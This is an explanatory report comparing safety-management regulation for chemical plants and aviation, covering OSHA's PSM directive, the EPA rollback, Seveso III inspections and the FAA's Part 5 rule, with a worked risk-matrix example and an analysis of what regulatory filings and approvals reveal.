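In 2024, OSHA replaced its main enforcement guidance, first issued in 1992 and later revised, with directive CPL 02-01-065, according to the North Carolina Department of Labor's *Process Safety Management (PSM) of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (2024). The directive consists of questions and responses, some with a short scenario for context, and refers to OSHA's earlier letters interpreting the standard. Employers and inspectors who once had to search for those letters can now start from one document. The fourteen elements did not change, because a directive sets enforcement policy and can't amend the regulation.

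OSHA has also considered revising the 1992 standard, but the work has gone backwards. *Trump administration publishes its latest regulatory agenda*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, reports that the revision slipped from the proposed-rule stage to the earlier pre-rule stage in the fall 2024 agenda. OSHA then moved it to "long-term actions", where it remained in July 2026, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The law firm Orr & Reno explains that OSHA doesn't expect to take new regulatory action on such items within 12 months of the agenda.

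The EPA's parallel rule, the Risk Management Program, is less settled. Its requirements for the highest-risk sites, known as Program 3, have followed PSM since 1996, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* recounts. In 2024 the EPA went beyond PSM with amendments called "Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention". Under the amendments on safer technologies and alternatives, certain firms would have to consider whether they could use a less dangerous chemical or process, which PSM does not require.

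EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed on February 24, 2026, under a new administration, would rescind or modify most of the 2024 amendments' changes to accident prevention, according to the agency's summary. The agency wants to remove duties it considers duplicative, or burdensome where data may not be available to show that they would reduce accidental releases. It is hard for any rule against rare accidents to pass this test, and a lack of data leaves open whether a duty works.

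Opponents point to the accidents that still happen. In *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, the environmental law organization Earthjustice counts more than 2,800 incidents, with 113 deaths, at sites under the EPA's programme since 2004. Those totals show that the danger is real, but not how many of the accidents the 2024 amendments would have prevented.

The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) reported in August that the comment period had closed and that it expected a final rule later in the year. In late September, Earthjustice still described the rollback as a proposal. Beveridge & Diamond note that several of the duties at stake are not due to begin until May 2027. The EPA could therefore remove them for lack of data before any site has had to comply and produce that data.

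## The Seveso III Directive and how inspectors judge a management system

The EU's Seveso III Directive sets duties for the inspectors of dangerous sites as well as for the firms that run them. Each country must put every covered site on an inspection plan, whereas OSHA's random selection can leave a plant waiting many years for a full inspection. Inspectors must examine both the condition of a site's equipment and how the operator manages its hazards.

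### Tiers, policy and system

The directive sets two threshold quantities for each dangerous substance or class of substances. A site that reaches only the smaller one is lower-tier, and a site that reaches the larger one is upper-tier. Operators must add up the fractions of the thresholds they hold for substances with the same kind of hazard, so they can't avoid the directive by keeping several such substances just below their thresholds. For example, a site with 60 percent of the threshold for one flammable gas and 50 percent for another is covered.

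Both tiers must have a major-accident prevention policy, or MAPP. Article 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) requires the operator to put in writing its aims and principles of action, the role and responsibility of management, and a commitment to keep improving its control of major hazards. The operator must review the policy at least every five years, but must send it to the competent authority only where national law requires it. The operator must also carry out the policy, normally through a safety management system.

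Annex III lists seven matters that this system must address. The table pairs each with a question adapted from the list for inspectors in *Guidance on Inspections as Required by Article 18* (Papadakis and Porter, 1999). The European Commission and national authorities agreed on this guidance for Seveso II, which had the same seven headings.

| Matter | What the operator must have | A question for the inspector to ask |
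|---|---|---|
| Organization and personnel | Defined roles at all levels, training, and involvement of employees and subcontractors | To whom do the safety staff report? |
| Identification and evaluation of major hazards | Procedures for finding hazards in normal and abnormal operation and judging their likelihood and severity | Can the operator link each hazard to a measure against it? |
| Operational control | Procedures for safe operation, maintenance, alarms and stoppages, and for ageing or corroded equipment | Does the operator keep and review a list of safety-critical components? |
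| Management of change | Procedures for planning modifications and designing new installations | Does the system cover temporary and urgent changes? |
| Planning for emergencies | Procedures to foresee emergencies, test the plans and train everyone on site | Can the site muster enough people in time? |
| Monitoring performance | Continuing checks against the operator's own objectives, and investigation of accidents and near misses | Who starts an investigation when something falls short? |
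| Audit and review | Periodic assessment of the policy and system, and a documented review by senior management | Do the audit's findings justify its conclusions? |

These matters largely overlap with OSHA's fourteen elements, but PSM has no equivalent of the documented review by senior management. That review could be useful evidence, because an inspector can ask the directors what they changed after the last one.

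### What a small site owes

A safety management system must be proportionate to the hazards and the complexity of the organization. An upper-tier operator needs a system that follows Annex III, though it can be simple if the site is. A lower-tier operator may instead use "other appropriate means, structures and management systems" if it takes the principles of Annex III into account.

A small firm might, for example, draw up a table of its main risks, with the precaution against each and the schedule for maintaining it. *Assessment of Safety Management Systems of Major Hazard Sites* (Hailwood, Wood and Dräger, 2014) recommends this as good practice. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published the guidance. It grew out of a 2010 workshop in Fulda, Germany, where 33 people from inspection authorities in 21 countries compared how they judge management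 systems.

Some small firms that make or store fireworks, explosives, farm chemicals or fuel hold enough of these materials to be upper-tier, so they must run the full safety management system with few staff. One person may be responsible for all of it, and inspectors had noticed that colleagues sometimes see this person as "without a proper job".

Many small firms pay a consultant to write the system, and the inspectors complained that the paperwork then goes unused. Hailwood and colleagues advise talking to the employees, because the document may describe what the consultant believes happens or should happen. The Seveso inspection may be the only process safety audit at many of these firms.

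Proportionality is sensible, but it makes compliance harder to interpret. An outsider who knows only that two sites comply can't tell how much either had to do. When France tested the European guidance on industrial sites in 1997, it found that inspectors could also have great difficulty assessing systems closely tailored to one company.

### What Article 20 requires of inspectors

Under Article 20, inspectors must carry out a planned and systematic examination of a site's technical, organizational and managerial systems. They must ensure that the operator can demonstrate that it has taken appropriate measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, which puts the burden of proof on the operator. They must also check that any report the operator has submitted matches conditions on the site, and that the public has received the required information.

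Inspections must not depend on whether the authority has received the safety report, in which an upper-tier operator sets out its case, or any other report. An operator therefore can't delay an inspection by submitting a report late.

By default, no more than one year may pass between visits to an upper-tier site, and no more than three between visits to a lower-tier site. An authority may choose different intervals if it bases its programme on a systematic appraisal of the sites' major-accident hazards. The appraisal must consider at least each site's potential harm to people and the environment and its compliance record. *How Inspections Outcomes May Improve the Foresight of Operators and Regulators* (Ansaldi, Pirone and colleagues, 2018) describes Italy's rules as calling for an inspection of every upper-tier site at least once every three years.

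Setting inspection intervals by hazard makes sense, because an annual visit to a well-run depot uses time that inspectors could spend at a worse site. But it is a little circular, since a site with a good record may get fewer visits, which give inspectors fewer chances to find problems that would change that record.

Authorities must also investigate serious complaints, accidents and near misses as soon as possible. Papadakis and Porter thought inspectors should be able to make surprise visits too. If a visit is announced, the right staff will be there and inspectors can time it to watch maintenance during a shutdown, but the operator also has time to tidy up.

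### From the policy to the shop floor

An inspector usually begins by confirming that the system covers all seven matters. The inspector then looks for evidence that staff know, understand, accept and follow the procedures for each one. Hailwood and colleagues say that this takes more detective work than other kinds of inspection.

Some of the evidence is in documents. At large companies, inspectors expect to find major-accident prevention on the agenda of ordinary management meetings, along with a record of who attended. They can read the hazard studies and check what happened to the recommendations, compare training records with the tasks people do, and see whether maintenance is behind schedule. If the company tracks safety indicators, they should ask why managers chose them and spot-check whether the figures match conditions at the plant. They should also question a long period without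 reported near misses, which may mean only that people have stopped reporting them.

Inspectors also ask about changes in staffing, which can be as dangerous as changes in equipment. One high-risk upper-tier site went into liquidation, and its new management planned to start up a new plant while cutting staff. The authority told the operator it would assess how the new management coped. The authority did not object to the start-up once the operator had documented how it would keep workloads manageable and put competent people in each job.

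Papadakis and Porter recommend tracing a precaution through the system by checking that the policy exists, that a management system puts it into practice, and that the system delivers the right measures and hardware in the plant. An accident that Hailwood and colleagues recount shows why the last check matters most. A factory was expecting hydrogen peroxide when a tanker arrived with a different product, which contained sodium hydroxide. The gatekeeper announced it as peroxide. The tanker's hose did not fit the peroxide tank, which had its own coupling to prevent this kind of mistake. Maintenance workers then took the coupling from the other product's tank and fitted it to the peroxide tank. The tank exploded and flew over the factory roof, but nobody was hurt.

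An inspector visiting the month before would have found a policy commitment to prevent major accidents, the unique coupling, procedures requiring permission for a change like this one, and perhaps a hazard study that covered filling the wrong tank. On the day, the workers had no permission and solved the problem "the non-bureaucratic way", perhaps because they were former colleagues. If they had done this before, the permit file would have had no record of the earlier swaps, and an inspector who sampled the permits would have seen only properly authorized jobs. An inspector could discover such a habit by asking the maintenance workers what they do when a hose doesn't fit, or by comparing their job records with the permits.

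Other weaknesses are visible on paper but take technical knowledge to recognize. In April 2010, a nitric acid plant released more than 22 tonnes of nitrogen oxides during start-up, irritating the lungs of people across a national border. Investigators later found faults under every heading of Annex III except organization and personnel. The hazard study had identified low water flow as a danger but underestimated the risk. An inspector could have caught this beforehand only by disagreeing with the plant's own specialists about the risk, which is much harder than noticing that a study is missing.

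### How serious is a deficiency?

Hailwood and colleagues report that many inspectors were unsure when an operator's demonstration was sufficient, or how to document a weakness in a management system well enough to support enforcement. Most had trained in engineering, science or another technical subject, which prepared them better for judging equipment than for judging an organization. Until then, much of their work had been checking whether firms had procedures and defined responsibilities, often using checklists. This supports the sceptics' view of what passing an inspection shows, although the evidence comes from a workshop held sixteen years ago.

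The directive provides only a rough scale for judging deficiencies. The authority must send its conclusions and a list of necessary actions to the operator within four months of an inspection, and ensure that the operator takes those actions within a reasonable period. An "important case of non-compliance" requires another inspection within six months. If the operator's measures are "seriously deficient", the country must prohibit the site from operating. National authorities must decide which deficiencies belong at each level.

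Some national authorities have developed their own methods. Belgian inspectors are guided to look for defined measures under each heading, but a company can offer other measures or explain why it doesn't need the defined ones. Finland's authority, Tukes, gives each site scores. Kotisalo describes how a group used the Finnish scoring system on visits to sites in several countries. The group found no serious deficiencies, but the companies had chosen the sites outside Finland, and Kotisalo warns that the sample was not representative. Safety procedures differed between sites even where companies had common management systems and policies.

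The Joint Research Centre has also published criteria on narrower subjects, so that inspectors in different countries can look for the same things. *Internal Auditing Procedures* (Joint Research Centre, 2014) was followed by *Internal Emergency Planning* (Joint Research Centre, 2022), which covers a subject that the Fulda workshop had no time to discuss. *Common Inspection Criteria for Incident Investigation Programmes* (Wood, 2026) is the newest.

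In most countries that apply the directive, inspectors check that the operator's risk assessment is systematic, complete and accurate, but do not approve it. Hailwood and colleagues explain that an authority that approved an assessment might share the blame if the assessment had missed something that later caused an accident.

### How often inspectors visit

In September 2025, the European Commission reported on inspections from 2019 to 2022. Authorities inspected an average of 65 percent of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69 percent in the previous period. They inspected 86 percent of lower-tier sites at least once every three years, up from 65 percent. Several countries said the pandemic had made inspections less frequent.

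According to the Commission, authorities inspected the roughly 1,700 upper-tier sites not covered by the 65 percent figure under programmes based on systematic appraisal. An earlier summary of EU inspections, reproduced by the website Certifico, gives an annual inspection rate of 58 percent for upper-tier sites, or 79 percent without the countries that rely on systematic appraisal. A fall from 69 to 65 percent could therefore reflect either less scrutiny or more countries setting their own intervals. Some countries also counted the same sites as both inspected annually and covered by systematic appraisal, which makes the rates harder to compare.

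These figures don't measure the quality of an inspection. A short visit with a checklist counts as much as a week of interviews. Under Papadakis and Porter's guidance, a single inspection doesn't have to cover technical, organizational and managerial systems, as long as the whole programme does. A site could therefore count among the 65 percent in a year when the inspector looked only at tanks and valves. The rates also don't show how many deficiencies inspectors found or whether operators corrected them.

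They also don't show how well the inspectors understood what they saw. In 2007, national authorities asked a working group to recommend a common training syllabus for Seveso inspectors. The Joint Research Centre's *Competency and Training of Seveso inspectors* reports that the group decided against a single syllabus because legal systems and inspectors' duties varied too much between countries. It also found no particular evidence that one approach to training worked better than another, except that more training and experience eventually help.

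The next national reports, due in 2027, will use a simpler format focused on numerical and standardized data. This should make it easier to compare how often countries inspect, but probably not how well they inspect.

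## Safety management rules in aviation

Aviation law puts duties on the regulator as well as the firm. Annex 19, ICAO's standard on safety management, requires each member state to run a state safety programme. The government uses this programme to make rules, license firms, train inspectors, investigate accidents and look for hazards across its whole aviation system. Some hazards are noticeable only at that level. If three airlines each have one close call at the same taxiway junction, each might treat it as bad luck, but a regulator with all three reports could see a pattern.

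Airlines, aircraft makers, airports and several other kinds of firm must have their own safety management systems. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) sets out the current framework, which has four components and twelve elements.

| Component | Elements | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, objectives and resources | Management commitment; accountability; key safety staff; emergency planning; documentation | Decide who answers for safety, commit resources and write the system down |
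| Risk management | Hazard identification; risk assessment and mitigation | Find hazards, including those that arise between firms, and control them |
| Assurance | Performance measurement and monitoring; management of change; continual improvement | Check that the controls work, and look again when something changes |
| Promotion | Training and education; communication | Make sure staff can do their part and know why procedures change |

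Some components are more informative about a firm than others. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation—Report 2* (2024) describes assurance as the most active part of an airline's system, whereas policy and promotion mostly set up structures and plans that don't need daily work. Yet policy and promotion account for seven of the twelve elements, so an airline could have most of the elements in place before anyone had examined a flight.

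ICAO has just tightened the framework with Amendment 2 to Annex 19, which its council adopted in June 2025 and which became applicable on November 26, 2026. The amendment extends the requirement to certified heliports, operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, and the firms that maintain those aircraft. *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a set of ICAO slides for regulators, shows a more important change. Annex 19 used to recommend that states periodically review each firm's safety performance, but states must now monitor that performance and periodically assess the management system itself.

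The standard doesn't set how often states must do this, and a state can opt out by notifying ICAO that its own rules differ. ICAO also expected firms to need two to five years for some of the changes to performance measurement, but allowed only 17 months between adoption and the applicability date. It will be some time before an outsider can assume that a foreign regulator has assessed an airline's system.

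### From the executive to the flight data

Part 5 is the American version of this framework. It requires an accountable executive who has final authority over the firm's operations and controls its money and staff. A safety manager without a budget could find hazards but be unable to fix them. The executive signs the safety policy, reviews safety performance, orders action when it is poor, and keeps ultimate responsibility after delegating the daily work. The firm must also specify which levels of management may accept a risk.

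The FAA lists four events that oblige a firm to assess risk: introducing a new system, revising an existing one, developing an operating procedure, and discovering through monitoring a new hazard or a control that doesn't work. Staff must first analyse the system, including its purpose, environment, procedures and interfaces, and the people, equipment and facilities it needs. They then identify hazards, analyse the risk of each, decide whether that risk is acceptable and design controls where it isn't. Before introducing a control, they must judge whether the risk would be acceptable with it in place.

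In Part 5, a hazard is something that could "foreseeably" cause or contribute to an accident or incident. The FAA had proposed replacing "foreseeably" with wording based on potential, but kept it in the final rule. A firm therefore seems not to have to look for dangers that nobody could reasonably have expected, which limits what compliance can show about an unfamiliar technology.

Once the controls are in place, the firm must monitor its operations and their environment, audit its processes, investigate incidents and reports of broken rules or bypassed controls, and give employees a confidential way to report problems. It must compare the results with its own safety objectives. If it finds a new hazard or an ineffective control, it must reassess the risk.

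Airlines have unusually good data for managing safety. Flight recorders log speed, engine power and control movements, and analysts flag flights that go outside set limits. Observers also ride in the cockpit on normal flights to record problems and what crews do to make flights go well. The National Academies add that combining these sources is slow and costly, partly because recorders use different formats and airlines ask their staff different questions.

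### A route into the mountains

Part 5 defines risk as a composite of predicted severity and likelihood, but it doesn't specify how to combine them. A matrix is a common tool for this. Suppose an airline wants to fly to an airport in a narrow valley and uses the matrix below. The matrix and all the figures in this example are invented.

| Likelihood per landing | Minor: no injuries | Serious: injuries or damage | Catastrophic: aircraft lost |
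|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 | Senior manager decides | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Acceptable | Senior manager decides | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million | Acceptable | Senior manager decides | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion | Acceptable | Acceptable | Senior manager decides |
| Less than 1 in a billion | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

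The airline needs new procedures for the route, so it must assess the risk. Its team studies the airport, the approach, the aircraft and the crews, and identifies a hazard: in cloud and strong wind, an aircraft could drift off the approach path towards a ridge. The worst outcome is the loss of the aircraft, so the team rates the severity as catastrophic.

To get the likelihood, the team estimates that crews would drift too far on one landing in 500, and would fail to correct the drift in time on one in 1,000 of those landings. Multiplying the two rates gives one crash in 500,000 landings, which is unacceptable under the airline's matrix.

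The team proposes stricter wind and visibility limits, which it expects to cut drifts to one in 5,000 landings. It also proposes simulator training, which it expects to cut uncorrected drifts to one in every 10,000 drifts. Together, these measures would lower the estimate to one crash in 50 million landings. An aircraft that hits the ridge would still be lost, so the severity stays the same and a senior manager must decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

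At four landings a day, the airline would make 1,460 a year. The team's figures imply a crash about every 340 years without the controls and about every 34,000 years with them. Crashes would be too rare in either case for the airline's accident record to show which figure is closer to the truth.

Drifts, however, are common enough to count. The airline should expect about three a year without the new limits and one every three or four years with them. If the flight recorders show three in the first year, either the limits aren't working or the team's estimate was wrong. If the estimate were right, chance would produce three or more drifts in only about one year in 300.

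It is much harder to check how often crews fail to correct a drift. If the team had assumed one failure in 25,000 drifts, its first estimate would have been one crash in 12.5 million landings, and a senior manager could have accepted that risk without new controls. A completed matrix would show an inspector that the airline had followed the steps, but to find out whether it had judged the risk well, the inspector would have to ask where the figure of one in 1,000 came from.

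The airline also set the thresholds in its risk matrix. Part 5 requires a process for deciding what risk is acceptable but doesn't set the level, so two airlines could assess the same valley, reach opposite decisions and both comply.

### What the 2024 rule added

The 2024 rule extended Part 5 to charter, commuter and air tour operators and some manufacturers. It also added duties for every covered firm, including the airlines that already had safety management systems.

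A firm that identifies a hazard in its operating environment must now notify any organization that contributes to the safety of its products or services and that, as far as the firm knows, could deal with the hazard. In the FAA's example, pilots tell their managers that landings at one airport have become more difficult. After receiving several such reports, the managers assess the hazard and notify the airport.

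A firm covered by Part 5 must investigate the notices it receives, and the sender must keep a record of each notice for at least 24 months. An inspector could therefore compare the sender's files with the recipient's. This would be good evidence, because correspondence between two companies is harder to invent than an impressive manual, which a firm can write alone.

Every firm's safety policy must also include a code of ethics that applies to all employees and officers and makes clear that safety is the organization's highest priority. Congress had required a code for manufacturers. The code is almost no evidence of competence, since a firm can adopt one quickly. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Not Just a Date on the Calendar*, the pilot and quality auditor Raul Bonadia Rodrigues argues that employees learn the real priority from what managers do. If managers consistently put production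 ahead of risk controls, the written policy won't persuade anyone.

The FAA justified the expansion partly by citing past accidents. Charter and commuter flights had 215 accidents from 2015 to 2019, which killed 121 people. The FAA identified 35 of these accidents, all involving deaths or serious injuries, that a safety management system could have mitigated. For air tours, it identified four out of 33. It also cited the order from Congress, ICAO's standards and repeated recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents.

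Like the European figures on management failures, these accident figures are open to doubt because people can nearly always find, in hindsight, a procedure that would have helped. One commenter objected that none of the accidents described in the proposal showed that a safety management system would have saved a one-person operator.

Comparing operators with and without safety management systems would provide better evidence, but only 45 charter and commuter operators were in the FAA's voluntary programme by October 2023, and because they had chosen to join, they may have differed from other operators. The agency called the programme's evidence of safety improvements "anecdotal". One participant reported that managers now took formal action on low-risk issues in under 90 days and on high-risk ones within hours, which is encouraging but measures the speed of the response rather than its effect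 on safety.

The FAA put the rule's cost at $47.4 million a year, using a five-year period and a 7 percent discount rate. That averages about $18,000 for each of the roughly 2,600 newly covered firms, though a manufacturer will presumably spend far more than a charter firm with one aircraft. The estimate covers developing and implementing the systems but not fixing the hazards found through them, which the agency couldn't know in advance. The agency listed the benefits as avoided deaths, injuries, aircraft damage and investigation costs, without quantifying them.

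Small operators objected that the FAA had designed Part 5 for large airlines. The National Business Aviation Association said experience with other regulations suggested that these operators would need extra full-time staff or outside contractors. The FAA answered that firms could scale their systems to their size, and that the public expects a safe flight whether an operator employs one pilot or many.

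### An airline rule for design offices and factories

An airline buys aircraft that the manufacturer has already analysed for hazards and the FAA has certified. The National Academies explain that the airline's own risk management largely extends that analysis and shows where to collect data. Manufacturers have to do much of the original analysis themselves, and their mistakes may not appear until years later, when customers are flying the aircraft. Manufacturers therefore depend heavily on customers to report problems, which makes the new duty to share hazards especially useful to them.

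The FAA kept the four components for manufacturers and added other duties. A manufacturer must write an organizational system description, which summarizes its processes, the purpose of its products, the environment they operate in, and the people, equipment and facilities involved. The FAA had proposed requiring the description from all covered firms but dropped the requirement for airlines, charter operators and air tours. Manufacturers must also write an implementation plan based on the description and get the FAA's approval for it. Those that hold both the design and production certificates for a product must send the FAA a summary of confidential employee reports every six months.

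Designers also influence what anyone can monitor later. The National Academies point out that changing certified flight software to record more data is expensive, so engineers need to choose the data early. Software is also hard to monitor because it doesn't wear out like a pump. It keeps doing what its programmers specified, even if the specification is wrong or the aircraft is in a situation they never intended it for. The usual safety data may not reveal either problem.

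Much of the supply chain remains outside the mandate. According to the FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations* (2024), holders of parts approvals and of certificates for modifications to existing designs can join a voluntary programme. Some large manufacturers are encouraging their suppliers to adopt safety management systems anyway. AirPro News' *GE Aerospace Helps Suppliers Adopt Safety Management Systems* (2026) reports that GE is helping several suppliers do so, including Woodward.

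### Whether a process exists and whether it performs

Firms must give the FAA, on request, information showing that their safety management system meets Part 5. An inspector can use this information to confirm that a process exists, but needs other evidence to judge whether it works.

| Part of the system | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it performs |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable executive | A named person and a signed policy | Spending or schedules that changed after a safety review |
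| Risk assessment | A written method and completed assessments | Estimates with a sound basis, and later data that agree with them |
| Monitoring | An audit schedule and limits for flight data | Controls that staff changed because of the results |
| Hazard notices | A procedure and copies of the notices | Recipients who investigated and dealt with the hazards |
| Training | A record for each employee | Staff who can explain what they would do about a hazard |

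Rodrigues gives the example of an operator that identifies unstable approaches as a hazard and sends its crews a reminder. An inspector who checked only that a process existed would find a recorded hazard, a control and a date. To judge performance, the inspector would need to know whether the operating procedures define a stable approach, whether anyone reviews the flights that fall outside the definition, and whether managers quietly hold it against pilots when they abandon a landing. Flight data, pilots' reports and cockpit observations should also agree. The Flight Safety Foundation article calls assurance the hardest part of a system, and warns that a firm without such checks may mistake its paperwork for control of the risk.

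In its list of most wanted improvements for 2021 to 2023, the NTSB asked the FAA to require safety management systems in all revenue passenger-carrying operations and to verify that they are effective. The 2024 rule extends the requirement, but verification depends on the inspectors. In Aviation Week's *Sizing SMS For Business Aviation*, Jenny Ann Urban of the National Air Transportation Association, a trade group, said she wanted inspectors across the country trained to the same understanding of the rule.

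### Readiness for May 2027

Every US airline operating under Part 121 had an accepted safety management system by 2018, and those airlines had until May 28, 2025 to meet the revised requirements. Existing charter, commuter and air tour operators and manufacturers have until May 28, 2027 to comply. Charter and air tour operators must also file a declaration of compliance by then.

The evidence on readiness is thin. Hill (2026), in *Over 25% unprepared or just starting to prepare for 2027 SMS mandate*, reported a survey by VAI, a helicopter industry association. Just under half of the 77 respondents said they already complied, while about a quarter of operators had only just begun preparing or hadn't started. That sample equals about 3 percent of the charter, commuter and air tour operators the rule covers, and firms that answer a survey on safety management are probably better prepared than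 the rest. In August, Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (2026) reported that most operators had not yet said they would meet the mandate.

Larger operators seem to be ahead of smaller ones. Urban said in early 2025 that many larger operators, especially those in the voluntary programme, had already built much of what the rule requires, while smaller firms lacked money, time and expertise. A small firm's system can be simple. One operator told a meeting of Urban's association that it tracked its hazards on a spreadsheet.

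A charter firm that finishes its system in May 2027 will meet the deadline before its monitoring has produced any results. For the first year or so, an inspector can confirm that the system exists but will have little evidence of how well it performs.

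## What is filed, accepted or approved before a firm operates

Until a safety management system has been running for a while, outsiders can judge it only by what the firm filed with its regulator and how the regulator responded. Some regulators receive no filing, while others read the firm's safety case before a plant opens and can forbid it to operate.

Acceptance means that the regulator does not object to a document, while approval is a formal decision that the firm needs before it may proceed. The FAA's *Implementation Plan Approval, Verification, and Evaluation of Safety Management Systems* (2024), which instructs the agency's staff, reserves "approved" for documents that a regulation requires the FAA to approve. Staff "accept" a document when no regulation requires approval but they have reviewed it and found it consistent with Part 5. Approval therefore doesn't necessarily involve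 a closer reading than acceptance. The difference between the two matters less than whether the regulator examined a plan or a working system.

The table runs roughly from the least review before operation to the most.

| Model | Who reads the document | Test | Legal effect | What an outsider may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSM | Nobody, because the records stay on site | None | None | Nothing until OSHA inspects |
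| Seveso prevention policy (MAPP) | The authority, where national law requires the firm to send it | Depends on national law | Meets the duty to send it | At most, that managers have written a policy |
| EPA risk management plan | Software | Every required entry has something in it | Meets the duty to file | The site exists, and an official has vouched for the details |
| Existing charter and air tour operators | The local FAA office, which records it | The declaration has the required contents | Meets the duty to file | A senior manager has signed for the system |
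| Aircraft manufacturers | At least one FAA inspector and one engineer | The plan describes how the firm meets or will meet Part 5 | FAA approves the plan | The firm has a plan that covers the rule |
| New airlines and charter operators | FAA certification staff | The system meets Part 5 | The firm can't get a certificate without it | The FAA has examined the system's design and some of its early performance |
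| Upper-tier Seveso safety report | The competent authority | The operator has demonstrated control of its major hazards | The authority sends back its conclusions and can prohibit operation | The authority read the case and did not forbid the site to operate |

### Filing without review

An employer covered by PSM sends OSHA nothing before starting a process. It does its own pre-startup safety review and keeps its hazard analyses and procedures at the plant. This is one reason OSHA has to estimate how many sites it regulates. It also means that a plant with no safety management system can look the same from outside as a plant with an excellent one.

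A Seveso operator may not have to send in its major-accident prevention policy either. Where national law requires it, the European Union directive requires the operator of a new site to send the policy a reasonable time before construction or operation begins. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an official has seen the policy without knowing the country's law. Even if one has, the policy mostly contains aims and commitments, which a badly run firm can write.

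Under the EPA's Risk Management Program, firms file a plan in a government database. Only a certifying official, who must be an owner or operator of the site, can submit it, and that person must certify that the information is accurate and complete. Software then checks whether the firm has filled in all the required entries, according to SAFTENG's *How does EPA verify accuracy and completeness of RMPs?*, which reproduces the agency's answer. It does not check whether the entries are true or whether the firm complies with the programme. The official gets an automatic e-mail as a receipt.

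A firm could therefore enter a date for a hazard review that never took place and still get its receipt. The filing is still useful because the government knows the site exists, and inspectors, who check plans separately, have a signed account to compare with the plant. The firm must also update the plan at least every five years, and sooner after certain changes.

Charter and air tour operators that were already flying when the FAA's 2024 rule took effect file even less. Their declaration of compliance needs only four things, according to the FAA's *SMS Implementation for 14 CFR Parts 121 and 135 Certificate Holders* (2026): the firm's name and any certificate number, its address, a statement that it has developed and implemented a system that meets Part 5, and the signature of the accountable executive or another senior manager. The firm doesn't have to attach a manual, and if it attaches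 one, the inspector doesn't have to evaluate the system's design at that point.

The local office acknowledges receipt and updates the firm's entry in the FAA's database. Inspectors will check the system later, during routine surveillance. In Business Aviation Insider's *Operators Share Updates on Expanded SMS Mandate* (2026), the consultant Amanda Ferraro warned operators against copying another firm's manual and changing the name, because the FAA will check whether they follow it. An operator could still fly passengers under a copied manual until an inspector came.

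The declaration is a legal document, so signing a false one is a risk. A signature shows that somebody senior was willing to take that risk, but not that they knew enough to judge the system. An owner who misunderstands Part 5 can still sign in good faith.

### New operators and new plants

A charter firm that applied for its certificate after the rule took effect goes through a much more extensive review. Before it can carry passengers, it has to satisfy FAA staff, who work through questions about the design of its safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion, and then about how those processes perform. The evidence about an existing charter firm and a newcomer may therefore be quite different even though both are under the same rule, because the FAA has examined only the newcomer's system.

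Upper-tier Seveso sites also face a substantive review. Under Article 10 of the directive, the operator of a new site must send the competent authority a safety report before construction or operation begins. The authority examines the report, tells the operator its conclusions and, where appropriate, prohibits the site from starting up. But Hailwood and colleagues reported that most authorities avoid approving the operator's risk assessment. The fact that a site is operating is therefore good evidence that the authority saw no glaring fault, but weaker evidence that it agreed with the analysis.

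### Approving a manufacturer's plan

Aircraft manufacturers need the FAA's approval for their plan to implement a safety management system. No other firms under Part 5 now need approval for a document about their system. An FAA team should review the plan within 60 days. The team checks whether it describes the policies, processes or procedures by which the firm meets, or intends to meet, Part 5.

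In *Part 5 Overview*, a set of FAA slides for manufacturers, Eick (2024) described the plan as a commitment to build a system. The agency offers a template, and the firm can mark each part of the rule as "complete" or give an expected date. Eick added that staff would later check firms against Part 5, rather than against what the firm had promised, as British offshore inspectors do.

The FAA learns something about a firm's competence from the later checks. Staff first verify that the firm has the necessary policies and procedures, then return 12 to 18 months later to evaluate whether the system operates as Part 5 requires. Before each check, they agree on a date with the firm and give it the questions, whereas OSHA keeps its questions secret. If any answer is "no", the firm corrects the fault and staff check again. An outsider would learn more about the firm's competence from the number of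 attempts it needed than from the final letter.

Existing manufacturers had to file their plans by November 28, 2024, and must have working systems by May 28, 2027. The FAA aims to finish these checks within six months of that deadline, so the last evaluations could take place around May 2029, four and a half years after the plans were due.

The gap is longer for a company that applies for a new production certificate. Before the FAA issues the certificate, Part 5 requires the company only to file its plan. The company then has 36 months to put its system in place. Verification could take another six months and evaluation another 18, so five years could pass before the FAA has confirmed that the system works. The company must still meet the older rules on design and quality control, so its production is supervised in the meantime, but approval of the plan adds little to the evidence that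 compliance with those rules already provides.

Acceptance under the FAA's voluntary programme for manufacturers is better evidence of competence than approval of a plan, because the agency accepts a firm's whole system only after the firm has passed both verification and evaluation. In October 2023 the programme had 30 participants that held design or production certificates, and the FAA had accepted the systems of five of them.

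### Why the FAA stopped accepting airlines' systems

The FAA used to review airlines more closely. *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015) gave each airline six months to submit an implementation plan and three years to build the system. The FAA had to approve the plan within a year of the rule taking effect. By 2018 it had accepted every airline's system.

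The FAA's proposal for its latest rule would have continued this practice. Airlines would have had to submit for acceptance the changes they made to meet the new requirements, such as the code of ethics and the procedure for notifying other firms of hazards. The final rule, issued in 2024, still required the changes, but airlines didn't need the FAA to accept them or the safety management system as a whole.

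The FAA gave three reasons for not requiring a separate submission from existing airlines. It wanted to treat them the same way as new applicants, charter firms and air tour operators. It could check the changes through its ordinary oversight. And airlines already had to show on request that they complied.

The last reason is the weakest, since a duty to produce records on request achieves nothing until somebody asks for them. The case for consistency is better, but it could equally have led the FAA to review every operator. That would have been an enormous job, because the 2015 rule covered 90 airlines by the agency's 2012 count, while the 2024 rule added about 2,540 charter, commuter and air tour operators, about 28 times as many.

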